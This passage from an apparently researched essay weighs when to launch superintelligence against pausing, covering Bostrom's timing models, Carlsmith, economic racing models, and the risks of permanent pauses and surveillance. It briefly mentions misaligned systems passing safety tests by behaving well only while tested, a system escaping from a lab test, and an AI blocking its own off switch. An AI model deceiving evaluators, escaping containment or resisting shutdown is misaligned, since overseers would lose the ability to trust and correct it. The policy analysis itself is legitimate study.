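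The 97% figure shows how much people would lose, on these assumptions, by never launching. It does not justify launching at those odds if waiting would improve them. A patient who would rather take a 97% risk than have no operation should still wait a month if that would halve the risk.

### The best date for people alive today

In Bostrom's timing model, people can launch whenever they like, and safety research reduces the risk by the same fraction every year. If the risk is *p*₀ today, it will be *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* is the rate of safety progress. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105. Each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance, so Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁ correspond to 40 and 1,400 years.

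If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/*m*₁ years that follow a success.

At the best date, waiting slightly longer makes no difference. Let *P* be the risk of a launch on that date. For each further year of waiting, a person gains one year of ordinary life, plus *rP*/*m*₁ years because the launch has become more likely to succeed. But the person also has a chance *m*₀ of dying first and so losing the (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years that the launch would have given them on average. The gains equal the loss when

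1 + *rP*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁,

and solving this for *P* gives

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should launch once the risk has fallen from *p*₀ to this level. The time this takes is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk is already below *P*, they should launch at once.

When safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *P* is about 19%. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk today is 50%, about eight months if it is 20%, and zero if it is 5%. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year would cut it by only about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which cancels the gain.

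Long waits make sense only at moderate rates of progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people gain so little by waiting that they should launch immediately. If it falls by 5% a year, they should wait 8.8 years, but at 50% a year they should wait only 3.9 years, because researchers soon finish most of the useful work.

### The best date for humanity

Someone with an impersonal view may care mainly about whether humanity reaches a safe future, and much less about which people live to see it. The background risk that matters is then *μ*, the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. The chance that humanity survives for *t* years and then launches successfully is e^(−*μt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)). Another year of waiting makes success more likely by *rP*, but it also brings a chance *μ* of losing the 1 − *P* chance of success that humanity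 already had. These two effects balance when

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *r*).

Binder published a minimalist model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. The model treats both outcomes of a launch as final, since failure means extinction and success makes humanity safe for good. It also implies that, unless the background risk disappears, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the launch remains, because some other catastrophe would otherwise destroy it sooner or later.

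If the background risk is 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, and safety progress is again 10% a year, humanity should launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.9%. If that risk starts at 50%, this takes about 38 years. The table compares this date with Bostrom's and with an immediate launch.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of a safe future |
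|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

On Bostrom's assumptions, about 61% of the people now alive would die during a 38-year wait. The survivors could launch almost safely, but the average person would do better with an immediate launch that had even odds of success. Humanity as a whole loses little by waiting 38 years, and avoids most of the nearly one in five chance of failure that comes with launching after 9.4 years.

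The two formulas are nearly identical. If nobody died after a successful launch, *m*₁ would be zero and Bostrom's formula would become *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is the impersonal formula with individual deaths in place of existential catastrophes. The answers differ so much because a person's yearly chance of dying in the model, 2.5%, is 25 times humanity's yearly chance of catastrophe. People alive today should therefore accept a launch about twenty times as dangerous as humanity should. A delay is recoverable for humanity but not for those who die during it, and in these models that difference changes the recommended wait by 28 years.

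The same reasoning applies to any group that fears for its survival. A government that put its yearly chance of being destroyed in a war at 1%, and expected superintelligence to protect it, would want to launch at a risk of about 9%. That would be about 21 years before humanity's best date, even if the government understood the danger perfectly.

Both formulas also assume that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. McAleese instead guessed that it falls by one percentage point a year, starting from 50%. On that path, with Bostrom's mortality figures, launching at once is best for people alive today, because the deaths during the first year of waiting would outweigh the one-point drop in risk. For humanity, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is best to wait the whole fifty years.

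### How much each year must achieve

Carlsmith asks how much another year of delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile, so he doesn't have to predict the whole path of safety progress. He starts from the roughly 0.75% of people who die each year and a background existential risk of about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he reasons, each year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by about 0.1 percentage points, if the aim is humanity's survival, or about 1 point, if the aim is to save the lives of people now alive. He thinks reductions of this size would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

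If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the yearly reduction stays above one percentage point for about 16 years and above 0.1 points for nearly 38. The case for delay would end sooner if progress were much slower or the risk started low.

In a footnote, Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's mortality figure of 2.5% a year is significantly too high. He seems to be right. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom derives the figure from an average of 40 remaining years, but this works only if everyone has the same chance of dying every year. Because most people die old, a population with an average of 40 years left loses far fewer than one in forty people in the first year.

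With *m*₀ at 0.75%, people alive today should launch when the risk is about 6%, not 19%. The best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 20 if the risk starts at 50%, and from eight months to more than 11 years if it starts at 20%. However, 0.75% is too low for a long wait, because people alive today will be older in twenty years and will die at a higher rate. The best date probably falls between the two sets of figures. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest therefore rests partly on a simplification that exaggerates how many people would die in the early years of a delay.

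Carlsmith also criticises supporters of delay who talk as though a pause would be worthwhile even at a misalignment risk of 1% or less, or who want it to continue until there is something like a formal proof of safety. Once another year of delay reduces misalignment risk by less than that year's background risk, waiting for such a proof makes catastrophe more likely. He warns that the background risk could itself rise during a slowdown, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build. But the years after a successful launch might still be dangerous, so only the part of the background risk that superintelligence would remove is a reason to hurry.

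### What people want from a longer life

If 1,400 years of life were worth 35 times as much to people as 40 years, they should be trying above all to survive until superintelligence arrives. Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone behaves this way, and that it is unclear whether the rest are making a mistake.

Bostrom allows for part of this, noting that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Studies in health economics suggest that people value length of life roughly in proportion to its 0.74th power. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 93%. In the timing model, this caution lengthens the best waits, but most are still not very long.

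Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after the launch is only longer and not better, a discount rate of 3% a year extends the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the extra centuries are far in the future and the danger of the launch is near. If life after the launch is also vastly better, people who discount the future want it sooner, and the wait falls to as little as 3.6 years. Without discounting, even an infinite improvement in the quality of life would shorten the wait only to 9.1 years. Beyond a certain point, a greater improvement mostly gives people more reason to make sure they reach it, and a failed launch would prevent that as surely as an early death.

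These are averages over everyone alive. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them have less time to wait.

### Pausing once the real system exists

The simple model assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. In the first phase, nobody can yet build AGI, so researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. The second phase begins when developers have a deployable system but hold it back. Researchers can then study that system directly and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several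 years at roughly the first-phase rate, and very slow progress after that.

For example, a system might have a 20% chance of causing a disaster when it first becomes available. Research then reduces the risk by 90% a year for about four months, which brings it down to 10%. Over the next year, the risk halves again to 5%. If progress then slows to 5% a year, waiting longer is no longer worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, so the best pause lasts about sixteen months. At that slower rate, reducing the risk from 20% to 5% would have taken 27 years.

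In this model a pause is worth most just after the system becomes available. Bostrom finds that the best pause at that point often lasts between a few months and a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to develop the system, they should often hurry to reach that point. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases AGI would normally take five years to arrive, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

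The advice assumes that a system is harmless until somebody launches it, but the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, and a system that could take over the world might also do so from the laboratory. In the example, pausing is still better than launching immediately if the chance of such an escape during the pause is below about 13%. But people who hurry through the first phase sooner reach the point where an escape could be irreversible, and they know less about containment when they get there. They also have to rely on developers to stop when deployment would be most profitable.

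The best length for a pause also depends on how other risks change in the meantime. If near-AGI systems spread dangerous weapons, waiting does more harm. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, waiting would do much less. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then do them no more harm than a delay of less than ten years at today's death rates.

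### A policy instead of a date

The models so far assume that people know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's safety-testing model, they know only that its risk at the start of the second phase is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with each value equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk on the same schedule as before. Researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its risk at that moment.

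By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to about 24%, and if it also passes the second test, to about 13%. If it fails the first test, they should raise it to about 64%. Bostrom notes that individual tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Repeated results, however, do separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible.

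The best plan is therefore a policy that gives a decision for every possible series of test results. People launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, whereas a fixed date can't adjust to the results. Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause and finds that testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. This improvement is the quasi-option value of the tests.

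The model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. If misaligned systems passed as often as safe ones by behaving well during tests, the results would not show which systems are safe. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results.

Carlsmith reaches a similar view of policy without a formal model. He would prefer restraint that continues through every stage of development, and he thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve the problem, followed by an unrestricted race. He would want standards that developers can meet and that regulators can revise if unapproved projects begin to catch up. International regulators would struggle to approve the next stage because they might need a system's secret designs to judge its safety, and a country in the lead would fear that inspectors would pass those designs to its rivals.

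### Growth with an off switch

Economists have mostly asked how much risk to accept for growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), society chooses how long to use AI. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but every year brings some chance of extinction. In the simplest version, as summarised by Houlden (2024), growth stops when society shuts AI down. Extinction is irreversible in this model, but the use of AI is completely reversible, because society can stop at any time, end the danger at once and keep the wealth it has gained.

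The best time to stop depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in that year. Society should stop when this ratio reaches growth divided by risk, which is 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (a relative risk aversion of 1), the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times richer, but they have run a 33% risk of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, so that extra wealth loses its value faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

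According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also reduces mortality. Rich people gain little from consuming more, but they still want to live longer. The hope of faster growth is therefore a weaker reason to take the risk than the hope of cures.

The off switch is the least realistic part of the model, since a misaligned AI might not let anyone use it. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that AI will take over the main decisions in society and that people will be unable to reverse this. They ask what a benevolent planner would do before that happens. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer never to build such AI if the risk could not reach zero. That preference may not hold if well-being can rise without limit as wealth grows, because a sufficiently rich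 future could then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study an intermediate case, in which society learns about a technology's dangers while industries decide whether to adopt it. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back, so part of the damage is irreversible. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as experience makes people more confident that the technology is safe. A technology that promises faster growth should perhaps even be adopted more slowly, if the harm it could do grows with its productivity.

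Gradual adoption limits harm that depends on how widely people use a technology. If AI damaged the judgement of doctors who relied on it, a country that had tried it in one hospital out of twenty could still learn from doctors in the other nineteen. Gradual adoption offers much less protection against a system that could escape from a single laboratory, even if the system had few customers.

### Rivals who may not stop

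All of these models have one decision-maker. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask why two firms in this position might still keep going.

In their model, each firm profits from having better technology than the other, but whichever is ahead adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping development is also irreversible. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning money from their existing technology and face no further risk. The model includes no background risk or safety research, and a pause would gain the firms nothing, so they decide only how far to develop the technology before stopping for good.

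A firm gains from another step if the step raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit, because a firm that stops at the right point knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and usually somewhat further.

If news of a stop arrives too slowly, neither firm may ever stop, making disaster certain. Faster detection reduces the overshoot, but when each firm suspects that the other may be reckless enough never to stop, it can also tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. In that case, firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With a lot of trust, two rational firms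 are very unlikely to race forever.

Carlsmith gives an example with countries in place of firms, in which the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, but a country that expects its rival to hold back may do better by also holding back. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country that assumes its rival will never cooperate can therefore help cause the race that both fear.

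### Promising both safety and speed

Governments that regulate AI may want to promise both that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that development will not fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when they can keep both promises. In its model, catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, while delay is recoverable until a deadline, after which a rival could take the lead.

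The model separates the danger of operating the current AI system, which grows with every month it stays in use, from the danger of each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down increases the first and leaves the second unchanged. A pause stops the advances, but the existing system remains dangerous.

The paper's main example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The deadline allows one extra year, for a total of 30 months. By then, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without protection. This would take about 17 months even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the example assumes,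 no rule could meet both the deadline and the safety target.

One plan comes close to this theoretical limit. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has grown by then, development takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety research. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would get no service for the first two years and would lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

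The 75% starting risk is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. In the paper, scaling the starting risk and the ceiling down together leaves the required productivity unchanged. But nobody has measured that productivity, and if it could be arbitrarily low, a strict ceiling on risk rules out a guaranteed deadline.

A government that does not know how productive safety research will be can fix either how much computing power goes to safety or how dangerous each new system may be. If it fixes the computing power, it knows when each system will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. If it fixes the level of danger, it does not know how long development will take. Someone who accepts the irreversibility asymmetry should prefer to fix the danger and accept an uncertain schedule. That preference is sound only if the delay eventually ends and does no lasting damage, and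 Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

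## Irreversible outcomes that delay could cause

People could repair the damage from most of the problems on Bostrom's list. For example, a later government could repeal badly written rules that added paperwork without reducing any risk. Others would be hard or impossible to undo. A pause might never end, or it might give lasting power to the people who enforce it. A catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented might also happen during the pause. Critics who raise these possibilities dispute the fourth premise of the asymmetry, that the choice to proceed stays open during the wait. They also dispute part of the first, because the world cannot recover from a permanent loss.

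### How a pause could become permanent

Barnett divides past moratoriums on research into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, but they soon resumed them under safety rules. By contrast, many countries still ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit, with no date set for lifting the bans. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a similar way. He meant legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years, though not necessarily forever.

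He thinks this could happen in several ways. Governments could ban the technology because people fear it. They could keep extending a pause meant to be short, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Companies in the United States are still allowed to build nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

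The German case is less clear than it looks, because an earlier government had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The moratorium revived a plan that many Germans had wanted for years. This fits another of Barnett's worries, that people with different aims could take over a pause that safety researchers started. Workers who feared for their jobs, for instance, would have no reason to end the pause once AI systems were safe.

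Barnett also expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe and not merely hiding its intentions. If governments demanded proof, developers might be unable to supply it for decades or even centuries. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so the longer governments waited, the larger the jump in capabilities would be when development resumed. Each extension would therefore make them more reluctant to end the pause.

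Even people who want a pause to end may keep postponing the launch that would end it. Bostrom compares them to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Suppose people count this year's outcomes in full and later ones at half value, and that a launch brings a danger weighted at 10 in its first year and benefits worth 15 afterwards. A launch planned for next year is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so they approve it. When that year arrives, the danger counts in full but the benefits still count half, so the launch is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and they postpone it for a year. They will do the same every year, although nothing about the launch has changed.

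Endless postponement can also happen without any inconsistency. If the officials in charge are usually middle-aged and healthy, it may be in their own interest to wait twenty years. By then, other healthy, middle-aged officials will have replaced them, with the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

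A pause might also drive away the investment needed to restart AI development. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on only two things, cheaper computation and growing investment. Computation gets cheaper over decades, but investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would be hard to win back, and progress would depend on cheaper computation alone. wolajacy considers this worse than a moderate existential risk, writing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The phrase reverses the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

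The investment argument gives more reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one. AI research recovered from a slump in the 1970s and from another that began in the late 1980s. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $40 million in twenty years. One rich enthusiast could then pay for it, though well over a billion people would have died in the meantime.

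### What permanence would cost

Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have had. If reaching that level requires superintelligence, permanently relinquishing it would be an existential catastrophe. It need not be as bad as extinction, since people would go on living, perhaps for a very long time, and could keep improving their lives in other ways.

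A pause that people keep extending would become irreversible only if a regime took away their power to end it, or if some other catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. But the deaths of patients during the extensions would be irreversible even if people could still end the pause.

The example of developers who can either launch a system now or wait a year can include this risk. Launching now is worth 60. Waiting for a perfect warning is worth 75, which consists of an 80% chance of a success worth 100, minus 5 for the delay. Let *q* be the chance that the pause never ends, whatever researchers find out in the meantime. If never launching is worth 0, waiting is worth

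(1 − *q*) × 80 − 5.

This is more than 60 only if *q* is below about 19%. If the warnings catch only half of the bad cases, a launch after the tests is worth 70 on average instead of 80, and *q* has to be below about 7%.

In this calculation, a permanent pause causes a loss only if the developers get good news and still never resume. After bad news, they would have cancelled the launch anyway. The most damaging part of Barnett's argument is therefore his claim that no evidence would satisfy the regulators, because if he is right, good news would not end the pause.

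The example places never launching halfway between success and disaster. Someone who thinks it is much worse than that, as wolajacy does, might value permanent relinquishment at −100, the same as a disaster. Cancelling one dangerous system would still be worth 0, because the developers could build another. The table shows how small the chance of a permanent pause has to be for waiting to be better than launching now.

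| Quality of the warnings | If permanent relinquishment is worth 0 | If it is as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Below 19% | Below 8% |
| Catch half of the bad cases | Below 7% | Below 3% |

Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% cannot be compared directly with these limits, because it covers restrictions that might still end. Suppose instead that the one-year pause could run ten years too long, at a further loss of 5 a year. Waiting for a perfect warning would then be worthwhile if the chance of such an overrun were below 30%. If the warnings caught only half of the bad cases, the chance would have to be below 10%. If Barnett's range applied to a pause that had already begun, a pause with excellent tests might still be worth the risk, but one with mediocre tests would at best break even.

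### Whether a pause could last forever

Grace finds the fear that an AI pause would never end so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares those who hold it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its enthusiasts believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks that those who fear a permanent pause must trust the present generation far more than later ones, since they would give up a great deal to have the present generation make the decision.

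People can also give up a technology without forgetting it, as Germans did with nuclear power and scientists did with human cloning. But people can get electricity from other sources and have children in other ways, while a country that resumed AI development alone might become far richer than its neighbours. Barnett himself makes this point by comparing such a country to a tax haven. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens because any small country can profit by becoming one.

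Grace's reply about later generations is stronger. If people a century from now know far more about AI and still decide not to build superintelligence, they may be right. But Bostrom's example of the swimmer suggests that people could keep postponing a launch without ever concluding that it should not happen.

Carlsmith believes that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he expects real restraint to be too imperfect to prevent it forever. Inspectors can find large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader's performance in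 a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half.

Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on algorithms, with less computing power for experiments. AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially much longer, but that pauses of several decades might be impossible.

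Critics of pauses often say both that a rogue project would build superintelligence anyway and that the pause would last forever. The same pause cannot do both, because a permanent pause means superintelligence is never built. Someone who is 80% sure that a rogue project would succeed can therefore put the chance of permanence at 20% at most. A critic can consistently claim that weak pauses would fail and strong ones would last, which is roughly Barnett's position. He thinks a long pause would collapse without something like a world government, and that with one it might continue for centuries, until people came to see technological stagnation as natural.

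A moratorium on nuclear tests, one of Barnett's examples of a pause that became permanent, also failed to stop testing completely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The treaty is still in force, partly because it allowed them to keep testing underground.

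Developers who ignore a pause are dangerous because they are likely to be less careful than those who obey it. But they also reduce the risk that the pause becomes permanent. Governments that tighten enforcement to stop them raise that risk again.

A pause has to meet the same demanding standard as a tyranny to count as permanent. If a pause had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting forty years but only about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand. From an impersonal view, a forty-year pause is a long delay with considerable background risk, though for most people alive today it might as well be permanent.

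Some supporters want a pause that could last indefinitely. The best outcome described in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) is a global pause lasting decades. People would use the time either to prepare for superintelligence, for instance by solving alignment or increasing human intelligence, or to "fortify" the pause so that it need not end. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom thinks they want superintelligence eventually. They would first have people with enhanced intelligence solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects that enhancing people's intelligence and then waiting for them to do the research would take more than a decade.

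### Planning the end in advance

People who want a temporary pause can include a sunset clause, which ends the pause on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. If lawmakers cannot agree, the pause lapses, whereas an open-ended ban would stay in place. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to stop the institutions that run a pause from entrenching themselves.

A sunset clause achieves little if renewal becomes routine. Since Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, American presidents have renewed it more than forty times. A pause could also end too soon. If lawmakers have a 90% chance of renewing it each year, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals, so researchers who needed ten years would probably not get them.

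A pause can end when stated conditions are met instead of on a fixed date. Irving and Lifland propose conditions for a pause that others refuse to join. If everyone joined, developers would need another way to show that it was time to continue.

Bostrom thinks that letting developers build and deploy AGI once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to make the criteria precise enough. Officials can always use vague criteria to delay approval by asking for one more test, but if the criteria are precise, developers can train a system to pass the tests without making it safe.

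### Power gained by enforcing a pause

A long pause might need far more intrusive controls than a short one. At first, inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and the largest data centres, but as algorithms improved and chips became cheaper, smaller projects would become dangerous too. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1 billion when the pause begins, the computing power it needs halves every eight months, and the price of computing power halves every two and a half years. Ten years later, the same run would cost about $2,000. Even if the pause slowed algorithmic progress so that the computing power needed halved only every two years, the run would cost only about $2 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

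To stop such projects, governments would have to watch ordinary businesses and perhaps researchers' conversations, since better algorithms can spread as ideas. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects worldwide "extremely scary", and much scarier than controls on chips. Barnett suspects that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would require a global police state, though he is uncertain. Creating such a state might also mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

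He adds that the effects of such a regime could outlast the pause. East Germany's regime left a lasting effect on people's attitudes, and East and West Germans still vote differently decades after reunification. The example is also somewhat reassuring, because East Germans were able to get rid of the regime even though its secret police had been among the most thorough in history. They held free elections within five months of the fall of the Berlin Wall.

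Some supporters of a treaty reply that it would not require a world government, because each country could enforce the ban within its own borders, as countries already do with limits on nuclear material. Critics answer that controls on computer chips would reach much further than controls on uranium, which has few uses, because nearly every business depends on chips. Even without a world government, each national government would gain new tools for controlling its own people.

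Other supporters think people would abandon a pause before they accepted a police state. This seems likely in a democracy, and is another reason to expect a pause to end. But about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, whose rulers could use a treaty as an excuse for surveillance they wanted anyway.

Power could also pass to whoever decides when development may resume. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could work similarly. Rival countries have no neutral body to take this role, and neither side would want inspectors to learn its secrets. The rivals might therefore merge their work into a single international project, or one country might use AI to gain enough military power to impose the rules on everyone else. In both cases, whoever decided whether to go ahead would also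 control the resulting AI.

A national pause can have a similar effect if it exempts work on national security. Bostrom warns that AI development would then move from companies to the military, where it would be less open to democratic oversight and more useful to someone planning a coup. The public might think that development had stopped while it continued in secret.

Until someone builds much more capable AI, those who enforce a pause will still need inspectors, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. That makes the enforcers' power easier to reverse than power enforced by obedient machines. The end of the pause is probably the most dangerous moment. An organisation that has spent years preventing everyone else from building advanced AI could then build it alone and stop depending on people. Dividing oversight among several independent bodies, as Carlsmith suggests, would matter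 most at that point.

### A lead that nobody can win back

If only some countries pause, others gain on them. Carlsmith thinks democracies might lose some or all of their lead in practice, although everyone could in principle agree to stop where they are. Democracies might restrict their own companies while authoritarian states did not, or an international agreement might give those states time to catch up and access to secret designs.

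Countries can usually recover from losing a technological lead. European aircraft makers once trailed far behind Boeing, but Airbus now delivers more airliners. The loss would be irreversible if an authoritarian state overtook the democracies and used superintelligence to gain permanent military and economic dominance. The state would have to pull ahead, not merely catch up, and it would have to control the superintelligence it built.

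Some people who worry about misalignment dismiss the danger of permanent rule by a small group, either because they doubt that anyone could control superintelligence or because they think extinction would be far worse than any tyranny. Carlsmith thinks neither reason justifies ignoring the danger. Supporters of delay who call such rule irreversible when it results from a race must also call it irreversible when it results from a pause.

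The danger is greatest for long pauses that only one side observes. Lifland acknowledges that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. He would pause first and negotiate afterwards, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, the United States would have given up some of its lead and might not regain it before the race ended.

Racing can concentrate power too, because a company or country that rushes ahead gains power over everyone behind it, even if it intends to use its lead to work on safety. Carlsmith points out that a slower transition would give societies more time to adapt their checks and balances. It could also appeal to governments that do not believe in misalignment but fear that a rival will use AI to seize military supremacy.

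Delay could make lasting concentration of power more or less likely, depending on who delays and how. A company that stops training frontier models gains no new authority over anyone, whereas a country that enforces a worldwide halt through military superiority gains the kind of power that people fear from a race. Carlsmith leaves the overall effect open and warns people whose main concern is misalignment not to assume that restraint also reduces other risks.

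### Catastrophes in the meantime

A pause also leaves people exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce. Bostrom expects that aligned superintelligence could help people defend against new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. If an engineered pandemic destroyed civilisation during a pause, any survivors might never be able to resume AI development, so a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent.

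A pause in training would not remove existing AI systems, which could make these dangers worse in the meantime. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause carries a risk of about 1%. If existing systems raise the annual chance to 0.5%, the ten-year risk is about 5%. Assuming superintelligence would have prevented these catastrophes, a pause that lowered the risk from AI by three percentage points would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

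Governments could reduce this risk by allowing work on narrow systems that detect outbreaks or design vaccines. Carlsmith notes that the case for a slowdown becomes stronger if AI tools short of superintelligence can lower the background risk in the meantime. But a system that is good at designing vaccines may also help someone design a virus.

Enforcing an agreement to slow AI could cause a catastrophe. If a country expelled inspectors and began to rebuild its data centres, other countries might attack those centres with missiles or cyberattacks. Carlsmith thinks the threat of such attacks may be necessary to make an agreement credible, and that countries might even agree to build their data centres where they would be easy to hit. But he warns that a war between great powers could endanger humanity's entire future.

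Bertrand Russell's views after the Second World War show how fear of one irreversible outcome can lead people to risk another. Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, feared that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation unless a world authority controlled them. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept such an authority. He later changed his mind. The nuclear annihilation he expected has not happened, and carrying out his threat might have caused it.

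Finally, delay could make a later pause impossible. Governments can restrict AI today because frontier training requires huge numbers of scarce chips. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, after which nobody can control them. If researchers then discovered a serious problem, governments could no longer stop the technology long enough to solve it, because the hardware would be too widespread to recall.

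### How easily different pauses end

Bostrom compares three forms of pause. They differ greatly in what it takes to end them and in the lasting harm they could do.

| Form of pause | What would end it | Possible lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
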